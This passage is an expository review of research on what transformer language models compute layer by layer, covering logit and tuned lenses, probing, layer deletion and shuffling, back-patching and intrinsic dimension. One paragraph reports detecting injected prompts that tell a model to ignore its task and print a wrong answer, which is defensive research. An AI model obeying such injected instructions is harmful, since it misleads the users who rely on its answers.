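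The translators also provide evidence that coordinates drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, a translator trained at one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest loss. The loss was larger where the two layers' covariance matrices, which record how the coordinates vary together, were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78). The matrices gradually became less alike as the distance between layers grew, once the researchers excluded two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 and dominate the others. The covariance evidence is weaker on its own, because the matrices would also change if the axes kept their meanings and the model used different axes at different depths. The translator evidence is more direct, but it concerns only the directions that matter for the next token.

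A translator might do some of the later layers' work as well as undo a change of coordinates. If "York" usually follows "New", a matrix can learn to turn the direction for "New" into the direction for "York", whether or not the model has made that prediction by this layer. Even a pure rotation could do this. Training the translator to match the model's final output doesn't prevent it, because the model does eventually predict "York". The tuned lens therefore shows that an affine map can produce much of the final prediction from a middle layer's state, but not that the model has already made the prediction there.

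### Linear maps from one layer to another

A translator only has to get the prediction right, which is easier than reproducing a later hidden state in full. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear map between every pair of layers in the 48-layer version of GPT-2, using one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. Throughout the network, these maps approximated later hidden states better than using the earlier state unchanged, as the logit lens does.

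Up to layer 44, decoding the mapped vector also produced the model's final choice over 20 percentage points more often than decoding the original vector. In early layers, the token decoded from the mapped vector matched the final choice 28 to 45% of the time and was among the model's ten most likely tokens 62 to 82% of the time.

The contrast was greater in BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. In its first ten layers, the unchanged vectors almost never gave a word that the model ranked highly. The mapped vectors did so in 8 to 52% of cases, depending on the layer and on how many of the model's top words counted as a match. BERT's early and late layers therefore use very different coordinates, but a linear map still recovers some of the same information.

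Yom Din and colleagues concluded that transformers are more linear than the residual connection alone would explain. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) went further in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They took the hidden states at one layer, X, and the next, Y, subtracted the averages and scaled each set to a total size of 1. They then searched for the best matrix A:

linearity score = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²

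A score of 1 means that a linear map turns one layer's vectors exactly into the next layer's. The scores in GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models were around 0.99.

A layer can get the score that Razzhigaev and colleagues reported even if its entire contribution is non-linear. Suppose that a layer adds an update one tenth as long as the vector it receives, and that no linear map can predict any part of the update. The new vector then has 1.01 times the old one's variance, and a linear map can predict all but the added 0.01, so the score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. After 40 such layers, the score between the first and last vectors would be 1/1.01^40, or about 0.67.

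Their measurements support this. The layers' outputs were small compared with the residual stream, and linearity fell considerably when they subtracted each layer's input and scored only what the layer had added. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), a tool for models that process both images and text, also includes a version of the score without the residual part. The 0.99 therefore mostly reflects the small size of the updates. The updates may still be partly linear, since an affine map captured most of the change between layers in the small Pythia models discussed earlier.

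Razzhigaev and colleagues then trained small models with a penalty that pushed neighbouring layers' hidden states to point in the same direction. The layers' contributions became less linear, and a 650-million-parameter model's average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. It seems that neighbouring hidden states can become more alike even as the layers between them do more.

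### Drafts of the final answer

The lenses suggest that each layer contains a draft of the prediction, which the next layer improves. Researchers call this *iterative inference* or iterative refinement. If this view is right, the hidden states all have the same role and differ only in how finished the draft is.

Brothers and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-2 XL, using 330 English idioms with the last word missing. They decoded every layer with the logit lens and measured the error against the true last word. The median error fell at nearly every layer, even for idioms that the model completed incorrectly. This is preliminary evidence from one old model on which the logit lens happens to work.

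Belrose and colleagues tested the idea without decoding any words. In Pythia 6.9B, they compared each layer's update with the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed slightly away from this direction, so they tended to reduce the error. The cosine between the two never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, where 1 would mean perfect alignment. That is still far more than chance would produce, because they treated the vectors at all positions as one vector with over eight million dimensions. But over 99% of an update, measured by squared length, is at right angles to the direction that would improve the prediction fastest. Improving the current prediction may therefore be only a small part of what a layer does, and much of the rest may serve later layers or other tokens.

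Predictions read from early layers can also be very poor. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes "guess-then-refine", in which early layers favour common tokens and later layers replace most of them. Models settled on function words such as "the" early, while content words, facts and reasoning took more layers. This pattern might come partly from the method of reading. If a hidden state contains little information about the next token, a well-trained translator will predict common tokens because they are most likely to be right. A common word in an early readout is therefore weak evidence that the model has guessed anything.

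Predictions from later layers do not always give better answers. Belrose and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which the prompt contains examples with wrong labels. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. The later layers were presumably following the pattern in the examples, which would improve their prediction of how the text continues but make their answer to the question worse.

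### When the answer becomes fixed

Gradual refinement predicts that the right answer should emerge bit by bit. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, found something more abrupt in multiple-choice questions. They gave four models 100 questions from each of four datasets, with four options per question, and used the logit lens to rank the option letters at every layer. They defined the hard decision layer as the one where the model's eventual answer makes its largest jump up the ranking. The results for CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, were:

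| Model | Hard decision layer | Depth | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 56% | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 63% | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 69% | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 80% | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The decision layer was the same for all four datasets in Qwen and Mistral, and for three of the four in Llama and Granite. Further training on each dataset did not change the decision layer in seven of eight cases. Changing the number of options to three or five did not change it either.

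The name makes the jump sound more final than the results support. In Llama and Granite, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by another 16 or 17 points after the jump. Even Qwen gained 20 points after it when the options were labelled with Roman numerals instead of letters. The pattern was also weaker when Qwen wrote out solutions to maths problems, where only the top token seemed to settle around layer 25. Some layer must have the largest jump, so one would meet the definition even in a model whose answer formed gradually.

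A bigger problem is that the logit lens can't distinguish a prediction that forms late from one that forms earlier and only changes coordinates late. In the two-token example, the lens would do no better than chance at the middle layer and become perfect once later layers had turned the vectors, although the prediction was there all along. Yom Din and colleagues found that a fitted map often revealed GPT-2's final prediction when the plain lens did not, so the apparent timing depends on the method. A middle layer may also favour another form of the answer, such as "b" or "second" instead of "B", which Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge they did not count. The jump does show where the unembedding becomes able to decode the answer. Fitting a separate translator or probe at each earlier layer would help show whether the answer was already present in another form.

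### What the readouts leave out

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much of a hidden state a lens readout leaves out. They showed three models an image and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether it contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to recover other facts about the image from the hidden states, the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and the model's final scores for the two words.

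For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best single hidden state identified the object's colour 85% of the time, where chance was 12%. The tuned-lens scores gave 62% and the final scores 14%. In ordinary photographs, probing the hidden state showed whether a person was present with 94% accuracy when the question was about something else. The tuned-lens scores gave 75% and the final scores 50%, which is chance. So a single full hidden state contained more readable information about the image than the series of two-number predictions from all the layers.

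Some of the missing information was still there but harder to extract. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised accuracy from 75% to 90%. Tracking more words also helped. A linear probe recovered the colour 84% of the time when given the scores for all variants of "yes" and "no" at every layer. A full list of scores preserves nearly everything in the normalised vector, because a vocabulary has far more entries than a hidden state has numbers, so most of the loss comes from looking at only a few of the scores.

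Like other probing results, these show only what one can decode from a hidden state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the newer Jacobian lens as a way to study what a representation is disposed to influence. Still, the probing results count against treating a hidden state as little more than a draft of the next word. An object's colour or a person in the background doesn't help answer "yes" or "no" about something else, though it could matter if the user asked about it next.

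Information in a hidden state beyond the prediction read from it can also be useful to researchers. Belrose and colleagues tried to detect prompts with an added instruction to ignore the task and print a wrong answer. They looked for unusual patterns in how the tuned lens's scores for the possible answers changed from layer to layer in Pythia 12B, and this worked almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. An existing method that used the full hidden state at one middle layer did about as well overall, though it was worse on one task and better on two.

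## Processing stages: probing BERT, then deleting and swapping layers

Before nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, researchers had already searched layers for information other than the next token, including parts of speech, grammatical structure and meaning. Their results suggested that models work in stages. Later researchers tested this idea by deleting layers or running them out of order, and their experiments support a rough division into early, middle and late layers. The researchers also found that models still perform surprisingly well when some of their middle layers are removed or shuffled.

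### Layer weights in ELMo and BERT

ELMo, a system from 2018, turned each word into a vector that depended on the rest of the sentence. It was not a transformer. It had two layers of recurrent networks that read the sentence in both directions, which gave three vectors for every word: one for the word by itself and one from each layer. Earlier systems of this kind had used only the top vector. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, instead let each task learn its own mixture:

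mixture = γ · (s(0) · h(0) + s(1) · h(1) + s(2) · h(2))

The weights s are positive and add up to one, and γ sets the overall scale. On a question-answering test, the learned mixture scored 85.2, compared with 85.0 for a plain average of the layers and 84.7 for the top layer alone.

Peters and colleagues also tested the two recurrent layers separately. A linear classifier identified parts of speech slightly better from the first layer than from the second (97.3% against 96.8%). The second layer was better for telling apart the senses of a word like "play", with a score of 69.0 against 67.4. This was early evidence that grammar is easier to extract low in a network and meaning higher up. But the differences were small, and both layers contained both kinds of information.

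Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, applied the same weighting to the 24-layer version of BERT. For each of eight tasks, they trained a small classifier on a weighted mixture of all the layers while keeping BERT itself fixed. The classifier received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. They summarised the learned weights as a centre of gravity:

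centre of gravity = 0 · s(0) + 1 · s(1) + 2 · s(2) + … + 24 · s(24)

If a classifier puts half its weight on layer 10 and half on layer 14, for example, its centre of gravity is 12. As a check, they also gave a classifier only the embeddings, then the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up the stack. With Δ(l) for the improvement in the score when layer l joins the mixture,

expected layer = (1 · Δ(1) + 2 · Δ(2) + … + 24 · Δ(24)) / (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(24))

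Both measures gave the same broad order: part of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The paper's title refers to traditional language software, which ran separate programs for these tasks in much the same order.

Individual sentences didn't always follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers at first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying "toronto" as the thing being smoked. So information about the sentence's meaning seems to have changed a simpler decision that normally comes earlier.

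The two measures also gave different depths. For many tasks, the biggest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to easy cases that can be resolved with simple statistics. For instance, the embeddings alone were enough to predict 89% of part-of-speech tags correctly.

The centre of gravity is also ambiguous. It is 12 both when all 25 vectors have equal weight and when layer 12 has all the weight, so a middling value could mean that the information is in the middle or that it is everywhere. The weights for two of the semantic tasks were in fact nearly equal. A layer could also get a low weight because it stores a property along different directions from the other layers, since the classifier receives only the sum of their vectors. The measure therefore can't fully separate differences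 in information from differences in coordinates. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) says that the weights can suggest an order of processing but don't directly measure how similarly two tasks use the layers. The results may not apply even to BERT's close relatives, because *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) reports that they differ in where they store linguistic knowledge.

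Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence and found no conclusive support for a pipeline. Using their probe, GridLoc, they also examined token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and found regularities stronger than those that depend on layers. They accept that BERT's structure reflects language, but doubt that depth is the best way to explain it. This objection seems strongest against sharply separated stages; a slight shift from grammar towards meaning, like the one in ELMo, could still be real.

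### Deleting and swapping single layers

Probes show what one can extract from a layer, but the model may not need that layer. One way to test this is to delete it. Because a layer only adds to the residual stream, the next layer then receives h(l) instead of h(l) + u(l+1). Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely affected how well the model predicted text. Image networks with residual connections are similarly robust, while comparable networks without them are not, so the connections are probably part of the reason.

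Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger version on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted each layer in turn. They also swapped each pair of adjacent layers, so that layer 11, for example, ran before layer 10. Without retraining the models, they measured how often the altered model's top prediction matched the original's on a million tokens of varied text.

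The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy on this measure. The first layer was an exception, because deleting or swapping it left every model with very uncertain predictions. Changes near the end also did more damage than changes in the middle, where swapping two layers was less harmful than deleting one.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, on up to 16 models from five families, and proposed four stages:

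| Stage | Rough location | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Join pieces of words and names into units | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deletion does great harm |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build features such as word sense | Probes for word sense do best near the middle, but the logit lens gives no confident prediction |
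| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85% depth |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove poor candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Much of the evidence for the two later stages depends on the unembedding matrix. Lad and colleagues classified neurons by multiplying each neuron's output direction by this matrix and checking which tokens the neuron favours or suppresses. Like the logit lens, this method can miss predictions represented in coordinates other than those the unembedding uses, so prediction may begin earlier than the table suggests.

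They also tested sharpening more directly by running each of five consecutive layers twice. In the second half of a model, this made the final predictions more confident, and at around 80 to 90% depth it also improved scores on standard tests. That fits a final stage that narrows down the candidates. Still, Lad and colleagues treat the boundaries as approximate, because several stages may overlap in one layer and some tokens may follow a different path. Kowshik and Loftus (2024), in *Transformer Stages*, describe how other researchers have identified a middle stage by a peak in intrinsic dimension.

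### Shuffling, repeating and running layers in parallel

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's layers to painters on an assembly line. Each painter adds a few strokes and passes the canvas on. If they all work in the same style, leaving a painter out or changing their order does not ruin the picture.

To test this, Sun and colleagues altered a block of layers around the middle of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, gradually enlarging the block. They tried the same changes on BERT. In Llama 2, running the block's layers in random order did less damage than running them in reverse, and both did less damage than skipping them. Replacing every layer in the block with a copy of the centre layer did by far the most damage, quickly reducing performance to the level of guessing.

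They also ran the layers of a block in parallel, giving them all the same input and averaging their outputs. This was better than skipping the block but worse than reversing it. The average complicates the result. If M layers receive h and add u(1), …, u(M), the block's output is

h + (u(1) + u(2) + … + u(M)) / M

so each layer's contribution shrinks to 1/M of its size. With ten layers, the model gets only a tenth of what each one adds, which isn't far from skipping them all.

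Feeding the output back through the parallel block several times worked much better, and was the least harmful change overall. The best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the block. Sun and colleagues had predicted that more passes would help, reasoning that some layers may contribute only after others have. The formula suggests a simpler explanation, which could also be true. With ten layers, it takes about ten passes to bring their contributions back to full size.

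Sun and colleagues concluded that the middle layers perform different functions, because repeating the centre layer in place of the others failed. They also found that repetition pushed the hidden states outside their usual range, perhaps because the same layer kept adding similar vectors. Repetition isn't always so harmful, since Lad and colleagues got better results when they ran late layers twice. But they kept all the other layers, whereas Sun and colleagues replaced the rest of the block.

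The damage depended heavily on the task. Scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and ARC, a set of science exam questions, fell fastest under most of the changes. Scores on common-sense tests held up better. In one maths example, the model with parallel layers set up the right calculation for the price of three sets of clothes but worked out 3 × $16.50 as $50.50 instead of $49.50. Arithmetic may need one layer to use another's result, which is impossible if they run at the same time. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

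More recent evidence suggests that the middle layers matter for reasoning. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored attention heads by whether they tended to combine information with other heads or duplicate information that other heads carried. The heads that combined information were concentrated in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. In Gemma 3 12B, removing such heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, and removing the heads with duplicate information reduced it least. The scores are fairly crude because they use only the length of each head's output, but the removals show that the ranking identifies heads that contribute to accuracy.

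Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and tested it on sequences with other words, such as "oil pig pig oil". The probe worked best on what the middle layers add to the stream, and at about the same depth it became harder to tell which words were in the sequence. This counts against the idea that layers all have the same features.

### Small steps and unused depth

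Csordás and colleagues measured each layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 70B by dividing the length of what the layer adds by the length of the residual stream it receives. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle, and stayed lower until it rose again in the last few layers. The fall was especially large for attention.

They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but changed the final prediction about as much as skipping a layer in the first half. This suggests that layers in the second half matter to the prediction but work largely independently of one another.

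Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Most layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those tokens. The first half produces information that the model uses for later tokens, while the second half mostly refines the prediction at the current one.

One would expect harder problems to need more depth, because a layer can only build on results from layers below it. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a score of the same form as Tenney's centre of gravity:

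depth score = (sum of l · e(l)) / (sum of e(l))

Here e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. The experiment used maths problems at different levels of difficulty and questions that chain different numbers of facts, with 20 examples at each level. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

This is decent evidence that the models don't shift their work to deeper layers for harder problems. They may still use more computation, because a harder maths problem usually has a longer written solution, which gives the model more tokens over which to spread the work. The fixed depth doesn't seem inevitable, since small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps. Unlike the other large models, Qwen3 32B seemed to use all its layers, but it started to combine information from earlier tokens only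 at around layer 40.

If a deeper model doesn't use its extra layers for longer chains of reasoning, it may use them to divide the same work into smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this by fitting linear maps from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as one would expect if the larger model spreads the same work over more layers. They tested only this pair of models.

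In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found the same sort of stretching in Pythia models by measuring the angle between hidden states at successive layers. In Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned the vector by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers each turned it by roughly the same angle, about 26 degrees. The other 0.4%, usually the first tokens of documents, hardly changed in the middle layers. Across models, the average turn was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

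Liu and colleagues considered three ways a model might use its middle layers, and were left with averaging after finding little support for the other two. In averaging, the layers all make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel. They found little sign that each middle layer builds more abstract features from the previous layer's results, because almost every token kept changing by a similar amount. It also seemed unlikely that the layers follow a smooth path in small steps, because successive updates pointed in only weakly related directions.

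Averaging also predicts how performance should improve with depth. Suppose that each of L layers makes an estimate with an independent error of variance σ². The variance of their average is σ²/L. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should fall as 1/L. To check this, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = A/width^a + B/depth^b + C/data^c + constant

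to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind had trained to study the effects of scale. They got b = 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with the predicted value of 1 but doesn't pin it down. In their own small test networks, a smooth path could also give an exponent near 1 if training hadn't finished. The loss therefore can't settle the question alone, and the case for averaging rests largely on the comparison of hidden states.

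These figures are also averages over ordinary web text, so they would hardly change if a few tokens needed several steps that build on each other. Sun and colleagues found that changing the order of layers harmed performance on maths, which suggests that such cases exist.

### From input to output

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, looked for the depth at which a model stops depending on its input tokens and starts working on its answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on prompts like "Two months from January is", covering all 144 combinations of starting month and interval from one to twelve months. The models answered between 70 and 95% of the prompts correctly.

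To change the input, they took the average hidden state of "February" at some layer, subtracted the average for "January" and added the difference to the "January" token at that layer. If the model uses this information, its answer should move from March towards April. To change the output, they made a similar vector from the last token's hidden states on prompts the model answered with April and prompts it answered with March, and added it to the last token.

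Changing the input worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the output mainly in the last third. The switch was sharp in all three models. It also appeared when Haim and McNamee changed the interval instead of the month, and in similar problems about days of the week and clock times.

Some switch of this kind is unavoidable, because changing the "January" token can no longer affect the answer once the last token has collected the relevant information through attention. The experiment therefore shows when that information moves from one position to another, as well as when its role changes. It doesn't show that the hidden states change abruptly, and Haim and McNamee found that the geometry of those states changed more gradually. They also made a new steering vector for each layer, so the results don't show whether the layers share coordinates.

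### Why models survive the changes

The middle layers may be robust because they share a format, so each can use the output of almost any other middle layer. Another possibility is that each layer contributes so little that deleting or moving it hardly matters.

Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbours can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that each layer's update is a tenth as long as the residual stream, and that changing a layer's input by a tenth changes its update by a tenth. Deleting a layer then removes a vector a tenth as long as the stream. Swapping two neighbours keeps both updates but changes each by a tenth of its length, so the total error is at most a fiftieth of the stream's length. Small updates would therefore explain why swapping is less harmful than deletion, even if distant layers used completely different formats.

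Real updates aren't always that small, though. An update at right angles to a hidden state has to be almost half as long as the state to turn it by 26 degrees, as happens in Pythia 410M. The contributions also clearly matter in combination, because performance falls steadily as one skips more layers.

Shuffling a whole block is a better test because many of its layers then receive inputs quite unlike their usual ones. If the layers couldn't use these inputs, shuffling should work no better than skipping the block. Sun and colleagues found that shuffling worked better, so the misplaced layers must still have added something useful. This supports a shared format, at least in the middle of the Llama 2 models. Sun and colleagues also cite the high cosine similarity between hidden states at different middle layers, but this is weaker evidence because, as with CKA, addition alone raises the score.

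*Back-patching* moves a hidden state from a later layer to an earlier one. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues used it in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) on questions that require two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. They chose cases where the model got each fact right separately but got the combined question wrong. They saved one token's hidden state at a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer. The layers in between could then process it a second time.

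They tried this at the last token of the first part ("Imagine") and at the last token of the whole prompt. To trace the normal process, they also used Patchscopes, a method that inserts hidden states into a different prompt to get the model to describe them. The layer numbers below are averages for questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | Layers | "Lennon" first readable | "Ono" first readable | Failures fixed at "Imagine" | Failures fixed at last token |
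|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

These repairs are hard to explain if layers use different formats or contribute very little. Inserting a later layer's vector into an earlier layer should produce nonsense if the earlier layer can't use it, and rerunning layers that contribute almost nothing shouldn't turn a wrong answer into a right one. At the last token, the most successful patches copied vectors from upper layers into low ones, so the format seems to stay compatible across many layers.

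The percentages probably overstate how often back-patching works. Biran and colleagues counted a question as fixed if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 combinations, so some of the successes may be luck. No one can tell in advance which combination will work, so Biran and colleagues present back-patching as a method of analysis and not as a way to improve models.

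Even so, the results suggest that layers can share a format while having different roles. Biran and colleagues think that the model sometimes identifies Lennon only after the layers that could have supplied his spouse have run. Back-patching lets those layers run again with Lennon already identified. Mozer and colleagues illustrated the same limitation with the fishing trip to the bank, except that here the missed layers can be at the same token.

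These findings can be reconciled with those of Csordás and colleagues, who saw no sign that models use more depth for questions with more steps. In the table, "Ono" is usually readable by about the middle of the model, so both steps can take place in the first half, where Csordás and colleagues found that layers build on one another. The exact depths are uncertain, because Patchscopes runs the hidden state through further layers before reading it, and those layers might complete a step that the model had not yet finished.

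## How dimension and usefulness change with depth

Deleting or moving layers shows how much a model depends on them. Researchers can also study an unmodified model by treating the hidden states at each layer as a cloud of points and measuring the cloud's shape. The usual measure is intrinsic dimension, which rises and falls with depth in most transformers. Hidden states from the middle layers, where dimension is often highest, also work better than those from the last layer on many tasks other than predicting the next token. But estimates of dimension can differ a great deal between two layers that hold the same information along the same axes, so a change in dimension does not by itself show that a model contains several different objects.

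### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

The best-known estimator, TwoNN, needs only two distances for each point: r1, the distance to its nearest neighbour, and r2, the distance to its second nearest. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, used it to compare layers. It assumes that the density of points is constant around each one, at least as far as the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r2. The chance that it lies within r2/m of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume, which in d dimensions is (1/m)^d. With μ for the ratio r2/r1, this means

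P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

and the value of d that makes N observed ratios most likely is

d = N / (ln μ(1) + ln μ(2) + … + ln μ(N)).

Ratios close to 1 between the distances to a point's second-nearest and nearest neighbours indicate a high dimension. The median ratio is 2 on a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions.

Here is the calculation for four points from a larger cloud:

| r1 | r2 | μ | ln μ | μ after adding 1 to both distances |
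|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.34 | 1.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.47 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.75 | 1.01 | 1.50 |

The logarithms add up to 2.00, so the estimate is 4/2.00 = 2.0. Doubling every distance would leave the estimate unchanged, because the ratios stay the same. Adding 1 to every distance, as in the last column, raises it to 4.5.

In practice, estimates use thousands of points and depend on scale. Very close to a point, noise can hide the shape of the cloud, while further out the cloud may curve. A newer estimator, GRIDE, lets researchers choose the scale by comparing the distances to more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 32nd. They try several scales and look for a range over which the estimated dimension hardly changes.

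### Where the dimension peaks

Valeriani and colleagues mainly studied the ESM-2 and Image GPT families of transformers. ESM-2 fills in missing parts of protein sequences, and Image GPT predicts an image pixel by pixel. They represented each protein or image by the average of its vectors over all positions. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, then used GRIDE on five language models with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers each. They took 20-word sequences from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection called the Pile, and represented each sequence by the hidden state of its last token.

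| Models | Main peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters) | Dimension of about 20, 25 and 32, in the first third of the layers | A long plateau at 5 to 7, then a rise at the end |
| Image GPT (76 million, 455 million and 1.4 billion) | About 25, 28 and 32, early in the model | About 22 at 40% depth, then a shallow second peak in the two larger models |
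| Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B, Pythia 6.9B | Roughly layers 6 to 20 | A second peak near the end, smaller except in OLMo |
| OPT 6.7B | Roughly layers 17 to 23 | A smaller second peak near the end |

In the language models, the dimension was on the order of 10, although each vector has 4,096 coordinates. The peak in dimension seems to depend on what the models have learned, because it was absent from untrained models and much lower when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words in the text.

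At about the same depth, probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length and the particular words in it, while probes for grammar and meaning reached or came close to their best accuracy. These included probes for detecting two swapped words or a noun that makes no sense in its sentence. Classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also reached their full accuracy within the peak. Accuracy mostly stayed high in later layers, so this information becomes easy to extract at the peak but can still be extracted after it.

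Cheng and colleagues also compared layers by finding each sequence's nearest neighbour at one layer and checking how that neighbour ranked by distance at another. Sequences that were neighbours at the peak were often far apart at the first layer. The researchers concluded that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation. Since hidden states uniquely identify the prompt, a safer conclusion is that this information no longer determines which sequences are close together.

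At their peaks, different models had similar neighbours, which is some evidence that they organise text in similar ways there. Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict text better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the prediction error). But this correlation comes from only five models with three sets of text each, and OPT, with its late peak, probably influences it strongly.

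Valeriani and colleagues found that meaning was clearest where dimension was low, which seems to contradict these results. On the low plateau, about 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours were distant evolutionary relatives, compared with 40% at the last layer. In Image GPT, the share of neighbours showing the same kind of object was highest at the dip in dimension. In a preliminary test on Llama 2 70B, neighbours most often had the same sentiment at the first dip, at about 30% depth.

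Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over positions and judged each layer by nearest neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained classifiers. This could matter a lot when a hidden state varies along many directions, because a classifier can use only the few that reveal sentiment, but the distance between two points includes all of them. The same layer could therefore work well for a classifier but poorly for a neighbour search.

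### Profiles for different kinds of sentence

These profiles average over very mixed text. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the researchers compared closely matched English sentences in six language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used TwoNN on the last token's hidden states and made three comparisons:

- Clauses joined by "and" against the same clauses nested inside each other with "that", as in "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting…"
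- "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" against "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", which people find harder because a clause separates the subject from its verb.
- "The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold" against the same sentence with "friend" in place of "boy", which leaves it unclear who gave birth.

The harder sentences generally had the higher dimension, but the depth at which they did varied with the type of sentence. For the sentences with "and" and "that", the two curves began together and separated at or just before the model's usual peak (much earlier in Qwen 2.5 14B), after which the nested sentences stayed higher. For the sentences about the potters, the harder ones were higher only up to about the usual peak. The curves then met or, in four of the six models, crossed. Ambiguous sentences usually had a slightly higher dimension, with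 no clear connection to the peak.

The reversal may arise because Baroni and colleagues measured dimension at the last word. That word is inside the nested clause in the easier potters sentence but in the main clause in the harder one. If words inside nested clauses have a higher dimension in later layers, as the "that" sentences suggest, the easier sentence should overtake the harder one there. So the profile reflects the position of the measured token as well as the difficulty of the sentence.

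### What a change in dimension implies

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that estimates of intrinsic dimension don't track the true dimension. If they are right, a rise in the estimate from 10 at one layer to 30 at another doesn't show that the layers contain different objects.

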